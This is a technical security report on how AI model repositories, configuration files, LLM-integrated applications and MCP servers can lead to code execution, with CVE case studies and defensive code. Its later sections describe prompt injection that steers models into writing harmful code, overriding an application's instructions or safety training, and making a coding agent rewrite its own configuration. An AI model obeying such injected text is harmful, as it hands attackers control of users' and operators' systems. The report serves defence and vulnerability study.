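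A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. An attacker can create a valid signature for a malicious pickle file with their own key, so users need a reliable way to find out whose key it is. Even then, someone who steals a trusted publisher's key can sign anything in that publisher's name, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model that contains malicious code.

The signature also has to cover the files that accompany the weights. Otherwise, an attacker can still replace the chat template or a Python file in the same repository. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool signs a list of checksums for all the files in a model's folder. A changed template would then fail the check, but one that was already malicious when the publisher signed it would pass.

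## Why can a repository with safe weights still run code?

A safetensors file can't call a function, but other files in the same repository can still lead a program to run code. The most obvious danger is Python code that the publisher stores beside the weights. Even a repository without Python files can be dangerous if the loading software uses the configuration to decide which function to call or where to download code from.

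### What `from_pretrained` does

Most people load a model from Hugging Face with the `from_pretrained` function. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes it as a single call that downloads and loads the configuration and the weights. In the Transformers library, the call has four main steps.

1. It fetches the configuration file, `config.json`, which names the type of model.
2. It chooses a Python class that contains the calculations for that type of model. Transformers has its own classes for many common designs.
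3. If the configuration points to a class in the repository instead, and the user has allowed custom code, it downloads the Python file and imports it.
4. It creates a model of the chosen class and fills it with the weights, from a safetensors file if there is one.

Importing a code file from the repository runs its code before the library reads any weights. The credential-stealing repositories of November 2026 worked this way, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

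### Custom classes and `trust_remote_code`

The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` tells Transformers where to find custom classes. Clay-Atlas (2024), a programming blog, shows one for a modified version of the language model Mistral-7B. One of its lines reads:

`"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_bimistral.MistralBiForCausalLM"`

The name on the left is the general-purpose loader the user calls. On the right, `modeling_bimistral` is a Python file in the repository, and `MistralBiForCausalLM` is a class in it.

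Transformers should import the file only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The default is `False`. The setting allows the code to run without checking whether it is trustworthy. The code then runs without a sandbox and with all the user's privileges.

Publishers need custom code because a configuration file can only adjust a design that the library already supports. Siddiq and colleagues explain in their January 2026 study of model-sharing sites that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration could describe completely. A new language model may have its own attention mechanism (the part that calculates which words in a text relate to each other) or its own way of recording word order, and someone has to write those calculations in Python. Without the publisher's code, users would have to write their own or wait until Transformers supported the model.

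### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites, or hubs.

| Hub | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

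That makes about 46,000 repositories with custom code. Some may not need it, because on most of the hubs the researchers counted any repository with a `custom_code` tag or certain file names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`. The percentages also count every repository equally, whether it holds an abandoned experiment or DeepSeek-R1, a famous language model whose repository contains custom code. Text generation accounts for 64.4% of the custom models on Hugging Face, so someone who mostly tries new language models may encounter custom code in much more than 1.74% of the repositories they use.

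Publishers created fewer than 100 such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute that peak to the release of the Llama 4 and Qwen-3 model families. Their only evidence is the timing, and Qwen-3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of the month's total.

### Weaknesses in the custom code

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. Siddiq and colleagues traced which of these could run while a model loads, kept 67,009, and searched them with three tools that look for insecure code. These are the results for Hugging Face:

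| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Possible timing attacks (98%) |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | Unsafe use of NumPy or pickle with PyTorch (76%) |

Most of the Bandit and CodeQL findings are minor. An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false. In a timing attack, an outsider learns a secret from how long the program takes to compare it with a guess. The researchers accept that many of these warnings may not be exploitable. Semgrep's findings are more relevant here because they include 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization and 517 of a weakness that can let outside text run as Python code. A publisher can store the weights in safetensors and still include a Python file that opens a pickle.

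These results don't measure how many repositories are malicious. An attacker who controls a repository can write harmful code directly, without relying on a weakness in existing code. To look for such code, the team used a fourth tool, YARA, which searches for patterns from known malware. It flagged 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of malware.

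They also tried the scanners ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak reassurance because these tools mainly inspect saved model files, not Python source code.

### What hubs and developers do about custom code

In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution by hand, which is feasible with 16 repositories but not with two million. No hub isolated custom code in a full sandbox while a model loaded.

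Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, `trust_repo`. Many developers just wanted their model to load, and complained that some tools didn't pass the setting on or that a company's hosting service didn't allow custom code. Others didn't want to enable the setting, and edited the model's files or the library to avoid it. Some asked Hugging Face to add the model's code to Transformers, which would let users load the model without trusting its publisher's Python files.

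Some developers in the study wrongly thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information about a model, or confused it with choosing a particular version. People who post about a setting are often having trouble with it, so the discussions can't show how common these misunderstandings are among all users.

### FaceHugger and the misplaced trust check

Even a user who understands `trust_remote_code` depends on the library to enforce it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three vulnerabilities in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. Each let code run even though the user had not enabled the setting.

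Diffusers calls custom loading code a custom pipeline. Its `from_pretrained` function first called a download function, which fetched the configuration, looked for a custom pipeline and stopped if the user hadn't allowed one. Otherwise, it downloaded the remaining files. Another part of the library then reread the configuration from disk, worked out which Python file to import, and imported it without repeating the check. Unapproved code could run whenever this second part found a file that the check had missed.

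- **CVE-2026-44827** (severity 8.8). If the user didn't name a custom pipeline, Python represented the missing name as `None`. The importing part turned this into text, added `.py`, and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check didn't look for that file, so a repository that contained one could run code. The user could still get a working model.
- **CVE-2026-45804** (severity 7.5). Diffusers downloaded the configuration in one request and the other files in another. By default, each request fetched the newest version. If the publisher changed the repository between the two, Diffusers checked the old configuration and ran code from the new version.
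- **CVE-2026-44513** (severity 8.8). This covers three related cases. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, but the check searched only the model's repository. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so Diffusers never called the download function that contained the check.

Zaban and Shani trace all of these to a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action it should protect. That describes CVE-2026-45804. In the other flaws, the code checked the wrong place or didn't run the check, so they don't depend on timing.

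The timing attack would also be hard to aim at a particular person. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the files weren't already on the user's computer. If people made 10,000 fresh downloads of a model each day, spread evenly, an average of about 0.035 downloads would be in the gap at any moment. An attacker would therefore have to change the repository about 29 times, on average, to catch one user. Anyone who started a download between a change and its reversal would see the normal warning about custom code, which might expose the attack.

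Diffusers 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026, fixes all three vulnerabilities. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the release moves the check to the step that loads custom code. The maintainers advise people who can't upgrade to look for unexpected `.py` files in a local model folder before loading it, according to The Hacker News.

### A configuration entry that downloaded code

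Transformers had a similar problem, CVE-2026-4372, which became widely known in June 2026. A malicious `config.json` could make the library download and run Python code from another repository, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, written by the people who found the flaw, explains how this happened.

1. Transformers copied every unrecognised entry in `config.json` into its own settings, including settings meant only for internal use.
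2. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for the model's attention mechanism.
3. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers assumed that the repository contained a kernel, which is code optimised for a particular kind of processor.
4. Transformers downloaded the kernel package and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

The model's own repository could therefore contain nothing but safetensors weights and ordinary-looking text files.

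The public record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), gives a severity score of 7.8 and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to the last 5.2 release, and says the attack also required an optional package called `kernels`. Its account is probably more accurate because it traces the vulnerable code to a specific change in August 2025.

The number of people at risk is uncertain. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. The smaller figure is a better guide, although automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. A CISA assessment in the GCVE record, dated 26 May 2026, lists no known attacks.

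Version 5.3.0 no longer copies two internal settings from `config.json`. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security criticises the list of blocked settings because developers could overlook another dangerous setting. The kernel rule is stronger because it applies regardless of how the loader gets the repository's name.

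Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the first report, but the CVE record didn't appear until 24 May. The release notes listed only a security problem with kernels and didn't give its severity, so administrators who upgrade only for serious vulnerabilities had little reason to act for 81 days.

Another flaw let a publisher override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting. Transformers 5.2.0 has a loader for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to GCVE (2026), this loader took the setting's value from `config.json`, even if the user had set it to `False` (CVE-2026-5241).

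A less serious flaw, CVE-2026-80047, involves custom code for generating text. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) explains that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library save this code to disk before asking for permission. If the user refuses, the code doesn't run, but it stays on disk and might run during a later load that the user does trust. Hugging Face had not released a fix when CERT/CC published its note on 1 September.

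### Configuration files that name a function

In some libraries, a configuration file could run code even if the publisher supplied no Python file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported this problem in three libraries in January 2026. All three used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta.

Hydra has a function called `instantiate`, which creates an object from a description. This harmless description would produce the date 4 December 2026:

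`{"_target_": "datetime.date", "year": 2026, "month": 12, "day": 4}`

Hydra's `instantiate` function imports the callable named in `_target_` and calls it with the other values as arguments. The libraries' developers used this to create parts of a model, such as a layer with a certain number of inputs. But `instantiate` accepts any callable, including Python functions that run text as code or pass it to a shell. This has the same effect as GLOBAL followed by REDUCE in a pickle file.

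| Library | Purpose | Where the description came from |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (Nvidia) | Speech and language models | A configuration file inside the model archive |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasts from data over time | `config.json` |
| FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL) | Image processing | `config.json` or the safetensors header |

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this didn't stop the attack because it didn't involve the weights. FlexTok could take the description from the `__metadata__` entry in the safetensors file's header. Safetensors correctly treated the entry as text, but FlexTok converted it back into a description and passed it to Hydra. PyTorch's restricted loader didn't protect NeMo either, since NeMo processed the configuration separately. `trust_remote_code` would not address this kind of flaw, because the dangerous function is already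 on the user's computer.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. The developers of all three libraries have since added allowlists. NeMo's fix, in version 2.3.2, examines the name of each callable, then imports it and checks that it is an expected class or comes from an expected module. The extra check is needed because Python code can often reach the same function under several names. Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a denylist, which they describe as incomplete. As of January 2026, they had not included the denylist in a release.

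Other libraries may have the same weakness. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. These libraries are not necessarily vulnerable, because a library can use Hydra safely if it never passes untrusted configuration to `instantiate`, or if it restricts which callables `instantiate` can use.

### What pinning a commit achieves

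Hugging Face stores repositories with git, which keeps every saved version, or commit, of a set of files. Each commit has a hash, an identifier calculated from its contents and history. Users can choose a version by setting `revision` to a branch name, a tag or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The default is `main`, the branch that normally contains the newest version. A publisher can change which commit a branch or tag refers to, but a full commit hash always refers to the same files.

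A user can pin a commit by setting `revision` to its hash, then read the custom code once and know that later loads will use the same code. If someone later steals the publisher's password and adds malicious code, the pinned version stays the same. Pinning also prevents the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests fetch the same commit.

Zaban and Shani found a related timing problem in Transformers that affects users who have enabled `trust_remote_code`. In some cases, the library reads the configuration from one commit but downloads the Python file from a newer one. It prints a warning with advice to pin a revision, but runs the new code anyway.

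However, neither a hash nor a signature shows that the code was safe to begin with. Pinning a commit also wouldn't stop a `None.py` file or a dangerous Hydra description already in that commit, so the user would still need a patched version of the library.

Pinning one repository doesn't pin everything it relies on. An `auto_map` entry can point to code in a different repository, which users pin with a separate Transformers setting, `code_revision`. The custom code may also download more files when it runs. In the custom code from Hugging Face that Siddiq and colleagues examined, Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from the site as unsafe for lacking a pinned version. Users therefore need to find and pin the other repositories and Python packages the code uses before relying on a pinned commit.

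## How does text written by a language model become a command?

Loading a malicious model repository exposes the user to attack. A trustworthy model can also lead to code execution if an application passes its output to a function that executes text as instructions. Anyone who can influence that output can then affect what the computer does.

### From a prompt to an interpreter

Alt and colleagues describe a web application that solves mathematical problems in four steps.

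1. A user types a problem in ordinary language.
2. The application forwards the problem to a language model.
3. The model writes a program that should solve the problem.
4. The application runs the program and shows the user the result.

An attacker types a prompt that leads the model to write a different program in step 3, such as one that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. The application runs this program as it would run a legitimate one.

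Here the attacker is a user, and the victim is the company that operates the server. Prompt injection can also be indirect. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which an attacker adds a record to a database of job advertisements. The record contains text addressed to the model, and the chatbot then tells other users that there are no jobs. That attack only produces a wrong answer, but injected text can do more damage if the model's output goes to an interpreter.

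| Interpreter | What it does with text | Why an application might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `eval` | Calculates one expression, including any function calls in it | Arithmetic |
| Python's `exec` | Runs a whole program | Data analysis |
| A shell | Runs commands and starts other programs | File conversion |
| A database engine | Carries out a query, which may read, change or delete records | Questions about a company's data |
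| A template engine | Fills in a document and evaluates the expressions in it | Letters and web pages |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model in such an application usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. But the model does make some familiar defences less useful. In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL, the standard language for database queries, into a web form. If a model writes the queries, the attacker can ask for the whole table of users in plain English, and a filter that searches the user's message for SQL finds nothing.

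Templates can fail in a similar way. In one case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, an application gave the model's answer to Jinja as the template. Most answers contain no Jinja expressions, so a developer could test the application for weeks without noticing the flaw. The safer design uses a fixed template with a placeholder, which Jinja fills with the answer as plain text. Shifat and colleagues mention that a template flaw in spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-analysis software, allowed arbitrary code execution.

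### A calculator that runs Python

Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so developers often give them a calculator. The shortest way to write one in Python is this:

```python
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

If the model writes `(17 + 4) * 3`, the function returns 63. If it writes `print("hello")`, "hello" appears on the screen, because `eval` also carries out function calls. An expression can import a module and call the functions in it, including `os.system`. The tool can therefore do nearly everything Python can, even if its description calls it a calculator.

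A safer calculator reads the text without running it. Python's `ast` module can turn an expression into a tree. For `(17 + 4) * 3`, the top of the tree is a multiplication whose two branches are an addition and the number 3. The addition's branches are 17 and 4. The function below works through the tree and accepts only numbers and four operators.

```python
import ast, operator

OPERATORS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
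             ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def work_out(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](work_out(node.left), work_out(node.right))
    raise ValueError("This is not simple arithmetic")

def calculate(text):
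    return work_out(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

The top of the tree for `print("hello")` is a function call. A function call is neither a number nor one of the four operators, so the calculator stops with an error and prints nothing. Like PyTorch's restricted loader, the calculator uses an allowlist.

The list of operators deliberately leaves out powers. The expression `9**9**9` is seven characters long, but its value has about 370 million digits, and calculating it could keep the computer busy for a very long time. The application should also limit the length of the text, since thousands of nested brackets can crash the parser. With those limits, a manipulated model can still produce the wrong calculation, but it can't make the calculator run a command.

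### A file converter that builds a shell command

Suppose a tool converts documents to web pages with the program Pandoc, and the model supplies the file's name. A careless developer might join the name to a command and give the result to a shell:

`subprocess.run("pandoc -o result.html " + name, shell=True)`

This works for the name `report.md`, but if the name is `report.md; echo hello`, the shell also prints "hello", just as it ran an extra command for the folder name `photos; date` in the first section.

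Python can also start Pandoc directly, without a shell, from a list of separate arguments:

`subprocess.run(["pandoc", "-o", "result.html", name])`

Now the semicolon has no special meaning. Pandoc receives `report.md; echo hello` as a single argument, looks for a file with that name, and reports that it doesn't exist.

Passing a list prevents the shell from misinterpreting the name, but Pandoc can still mistake it for an option. If the name is `--version`, Pandoc prints its version number instead of converting anything. Many programs also have an option that sets where to write the output, which could overwrite a file, and some have options that start another program. The CWE catalogue lists this mistake separately as CWE-88, argument injection.

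Many programs treat everything after a lone `--` as a file name, so the developer can put that marker before the model's value. A stronger solution is to keep the model from writing file names. The application numbers the files the user has uploaded, the model picks a number, and the application looks up the path. This also stops the model from naming a private file elsewhere on the disk.

Shifat and colleagues sorted the sample of 100 advisories and found 11 instances of CWE-77 and nine of CWE-78, the two command-injection classes. Some of these flaws are in tools for MCP, while coding agents deliberately give the model a shell.

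### LangChain's maths chains

The calculator mistake became well known in 2023 through LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. LangChain's `LLMMathChain`, a fixed series of steps, prompted a model to translate a maths question into Python and then ran whatever the model returned. Anyone who could add text to the question could therefore run code on the application's server (CVE-2023-29374).

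LangChain later switched this chain to numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. But numexpr also used `eval` internally, which led to another vulnerability record (CVE-2023-39631). A developer who replaces `eval` with a library needs to check how the library reads its input.

A second chain, `PALChain`, was harder to repair. It used program-aided language models, in which the model answers a word problem by writing a short program. If a shop has 23 apples, sells 20 and buys 6 more, the program would subtract 20 from 23, add 6 and return 9. The model only has to turn the question into code, and the computer does the arithmetic. `PALChain` ran these programs with `exec`, which led to two similar vulnerability records, CVE-2023-36258 and CVE-2023-36095.

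These programs use variables and functions, so a parser for simple arithmetic would reject them. LangChain's developers instead added a check that blocked certain Python operations, but it missed one that an attacker could use to bypass the check (CVE-2023-44467). Pickle scanners that rely on denylists have the same weakness.

### LLMSmith's search for the same mistake

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at dangerous function calls and traces backwards through the code that leads to them.

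1. It starts with a function that can run code, such as `exec`, and searches the framework's source code for functions that call it.
2. It then looks for the callers of those functions, and continues until it reaches a function meant for application developers.
3. The researchers check by hand whether an attacker's text could travel along the whole chain of calls.

One such chain in LangChain begins with a function that creates an assistant for answering questions about tables of data and ends at `exec`. LLMSmith found 51 chains, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. The chains were short, with an average length of about two to six calls in each framework. The team reported 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. Developers had confirmed 17. Griptape's calculator tool, for example, ran the model's output without checking it (CVE-2024-25835).

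The team then tested 51 web applications. A model that can't run code may invent a believable result, so the researchers first asked for answers that a model could hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test.

Sixteen applications allowed remote code execution, and another allowed SQL injection. Fourteen of the 16 gave an attacker full, lasting control of the server, and four also let the attacker get administrator rights.

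The attacks succeeded on 17 of 51 applications, but that rate is a poor guide to language-model applications in general. The team chose 24 of the applications because their public source code used functions already known to be vulnerable, and the attacks worked on 14 of those. It found the other 27 by searching app markets and social networks, and the attacks worked on only three of them. Nine of the 27 apparently couldn't run code. Thirteen of the 51 applications didn't work properly, which accounts for many of the failed attacks.

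### A server that evaluated tool calls

Two years after the LangChain flaws, the same function, `eval`, caused a flaw in the inference server vLLM. GitHub's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) describes the flaw (CVE-2025-9141), which was in vLLM's parser for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models. The model writes a tool's arguments as text, and the parser converts them into Python values, for instance the character `5` into the number 5. When the parser didn't recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to `eval`.

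The flaw affected a server only if its operator had switched on automatic tool calls and selected this parser. The attacker also had to get the model to put Python code into an argument with an unrecognised type.

The code in this case ran in vLLM itself, not in a dangerous tool. vLLM normally hands the parsed call to an application, which decides whether to run the tool. Here, vLLM evaluated the arguments before the application received them, so the code would have run even if the application checked every argument and the tool was harmless. Python has a function for this kind of conversion, `ast.literal_eval`, which reads numbers, text and lists but doesn't call functions.

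OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it as important but not critical, because an attacker needs a valid login. That rating is reasonable for a server with a few known users, but the login requirement offers less protection if a public chatbot forwards strangers' messages to vLLM under the chatbot's own login.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the parser was added to vLLM in July 2025 and patched on 20 August, the day the flaw was publicly disclosed. The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.10.0 up to, but not including, 0.10.1.1.

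Structured output from a model can still become a command if one of its fields contains code. An agent in the framework Langroid filled in a query plan that included a field for calculations, then passed that field to a function in the data library pandas that evaluates expressions. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) introduce their study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, with this flaw, CVE-2025-46725.

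### How many known flaws depend on model output

Few vulnerabilities in language-model software arise because the software trusts what a model writes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects and classed 431 as traditional flaws, such as missing access checks. Of the 98 specific to language models, 54 involved the handling of resources such as model files, templates and datasets, and 28 of those were unsafe deserialization of model files. Only 24 arose because software trusted a model's output, of which 11 led to code or command injection and 5 to SQL injection.

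Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a flaw only if an attacker had to involve a language model to exploit it. Five researchers read the records independently and then discussed their disagreements.

| Collection | Flaws examined | Flaws that depend on a model's output or decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
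| An earlier dataset, as assessed by Ma and colleagues | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |

The definitions and the choice of projects differ between the three collections, so the table can't show whether these flaws are becoming more or less common. Still, they are a small share of the known flaws in each.

These flaws are also unusually serious. Of the 41 in Ma and colleagues' set, 51.2% had a critical rating. In 20, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, and seven came from displaying or parsing its output. The high ratings make sense because a flaw that ends at `exec` gives an attacker nearly complete control. The choice of projects may also have contributed to the high ratings, since the researchers took their list from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

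Wang and colleagues also found that 45.6% of 63,243 language-model services that anyone could reach over the internet had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. This figure covers every kind of remote flaw and reflects how slowly people install updates. It doesn't show how many of these services run code written by their models.

### How well models repaired these flaws

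Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could fix the flaws. Their LiLCVE benchmark contains the 41 flaws that depend on a model and 75 others from language-model software. They tested 20 combinations of five repair tools with up-to-date and older models. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and left the software's normal functions working. The attacks replayed fixed model outputs, so the results did not depend on whether a live model refused.

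On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that depend on a model and 36.6% of the others. The first average includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model that repaired only about 10%. The best combination, the repair tool OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41.

That combination fixed 15 of the 20 flaws in which software ran generated code, but only two of the seven involving generated queries. The researchers suggest that a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to find, whereas setting a safe limit on queries takes more thought. The size of the repair probably matters too, since the developers' own repairs changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that depend on a model and 14 for the rest.

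Part of the gap may have other causes. The gap remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for programming language, severity or year separately. It shrank when they adjusted for all the factors together, and they don't report whether it was still significant. With only 41 flaws, a few difficult cases can change the result considerably.

LlamaIndex ran queries written by a language model on SQLite, a small database engine whose ATTACH command can create a new file on the disk. A manipulated model could therefore create files wherever the program had permission (CVE-2024-12911). A failed fix searched each query for dangerous words and refused any that contained "attach", including harmless queries with the word in a column name.

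LlamaIndex's developers used a SQLite feature that lets a program refuse particular actions. SQLite parses each query before running it, which distinguishes "attach" used as a command from "attach" as part of a name. The check therefore works however the model phrases the query.

### Why telling the model to refuse does not repair the function

A developer could leave `eval` in the calculator and instruct the model to write only arithmetic. This may stop some attacks, but `eval` would still run any Python code it received.

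In the LLMSmith tests, seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution ran system commands after a plain request. Seven others did so only after the researchers added text that overrode the application's instructions or the model's safety training. The last two had restrictions in the software itself, which the researchers also bypassed. Liu and colleagues noticed that long instructions sometimes protected a framework by accident, because the attacker's short request then had less influence on the model's output, but a rewritten prompt could remove this protection.

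Attackers can also try more than once. If a model refuses 99% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

The risk also changes with the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle, in which an attacker tries to make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. They ran five versions of the attack against seven models and found large differences between the models. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore make an old flaw much easier to exploit without changing its code.

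Some attacks don't involve the model at all. LLMSmith's results include a vulnerable function in Langflow, a visual tool for building language-model applications. An attacker could reach the function with a direct web request, so no instruction to the model could have prevented the attack.

Refusal works especially badly when an application is meant to run code. A data-analysis assistant has to write programs that open files, and a request to open the wrong file may look much like an ordinary one. A strict parser doesn't help either, so the application has to limit what the program can access. Two of the 51 applications in the LLMSmith study ran the generated code in the user's browser, using a version of Python called Pyodide, rather than on the company's server. This made the first page slower to load and left fewer Python libraries available.

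## What risks does the Model Context Protocol add?

Under MCP, a user can add a stranger's tool to an AI application by editing a configuration file or clicking a link. An attacker may be able to choose the command that starts a server, or run a server that exploits a flaw in the client. Even if neither the server nor the client is malicious, an attacker can use prompt injection to send harmful arguments to a carelessly written server.

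### Local and remote servers

MCP has two standard transports, which are ways of carrying messages between a client and a server. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same computer. A typical entry in the client's configuration file looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["weather_server.py"]
    }
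  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes how such a connection works.

1. The client runs the command, which starts the server.
2. The client writes requests to the server's standard input, with one JSON message on each line.
3. The server writes its answers to its standard output, in the same format.
4. To end the connection, the client closes the input and waits for the server to exit. If the server doesn't exit in a reasonable time, the client forces it to stop.

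In step 1, the client can't check whether the program is an MCP server before running it. If the command is `echo` with the argument `hello`, the client receives "hello" instead of an MCP message and reports an error, but the command has already run. The technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this behaviour in Anthropic's official MCP software kits for every supported programming language.

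With the other transport, Streamable HTTP, the configuration contains a web address instead of a command. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* describes the server as an independent program that can handle many clients. It usually runs on someone else's computer, so its code doesn't run on the user's machine unless a flaw in the client allows it.

A local server can also use HTTP, but then other programs may be able to send it requests. Rapid7 describes such a flaw (CVE-2026-48989) in Windows-MCP, a server that lets agents control a Windows computer. In some HTTP modes, versions before 0.7.5 accepted requests without a login, including from any web page. One of the server's tools ran commands in PowerShell, a Windows shell, so an attacker could run commands as the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it lets only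 the client access the server.

### When a stranger chooses the launch command

MCP was first used to connect a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a server on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol. In that setup, the person who chooses the command that starts the server also owns the computer that runs it. Many newer products are web services that let users add MCP servers through a settings page. If such a service accepts stdio servers, the user's command runs on the company's computer.

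In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that many products let outsiders supply this command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 affected products, three of them unnamed. These examples show how the attacks differed:

| Product | How an attacker could supply the command | Response that OX lists |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Log in and add a server | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
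| Agent Zero | Add a server in the settings | None |
| GPT Researcher | Get the victim to open a web page, which sends the command to the program on the victim's computer | None |
| Upsonic | Use a permitted program to start another one | Warning added in version 0.72.0 |
| DocsGPT | Change a web request so that it asks for a stdio server | Fixed on the official website |
| Windsurf | Place text on a web page that makes the coding agent edit its own configuration | None |

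Eleven of the 17 products ran whatever command they received through their MCP settings. Some required a login, but at least one of these, Bisheng, let anyone register an account.

Upsonic and another product, Flowise, had tried to limit the command with an allowlist of programs. OX bypassed both allowlists because some permitted programs can start other programs when given certain arguments. This is argument injection, as in the Pandoc example, where a file name could act as an option. An allowlist of program names is too weak if outsiders can still choose the arguments.

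The settings pages of DocsGPT and Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only HTTP servers. Their backends still accepted stdio, so OX could alter a request from the page and add a command. Leaving an option off a web page does not disable it on the server, because an attacker can send requests without using the page.

OX Security estimates that the affected software has been downloaded more than 150 million times and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. Tom's Hardware dropped the "up to" in the headline of *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, which gives 200,000 servers at risk. Neither figure measures how many computers an attacker could take over, because a program that always starts the same local server with a fixed command is not open to this attack, however many people download it. OX's tests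 are better evidence, because the company ran commands on six live commercial services.

### Is the launch command a flaw in MCP itself?

OX regards the problem as a single flaw in MCP's design and repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the software kits. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic also said application developers are responsible for checking the input.

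Several other organisations, including LangChain, Nvidia and the makers of coding agents such as Cursor, also treated OX's findings as expected behaviour. Some replied that their product is meant to let users run code, and others said that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computer to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

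Anthropic's position is reasonable for the kits. The stdio transport is meant to start a program, and the kit cannot detect whether the developer or a stranger chose it. Python's `subprocess.run` also starts whatever program it receives, and if a file converter passes it a stranger's text, the flaw is in the converter. By the same reasoning, LiteLLM and DocsGPT had their own flaws, which their developers could fix without any change to MCP.

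But so many developers made this mistake that better warnings or safer defaults seem worthwhile. Besides the 17 products, OX lists five related vulnerabilities that other researchers had reported, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. Patching each product separately doesn't stop other developers from connecting a settings page to the launch command.

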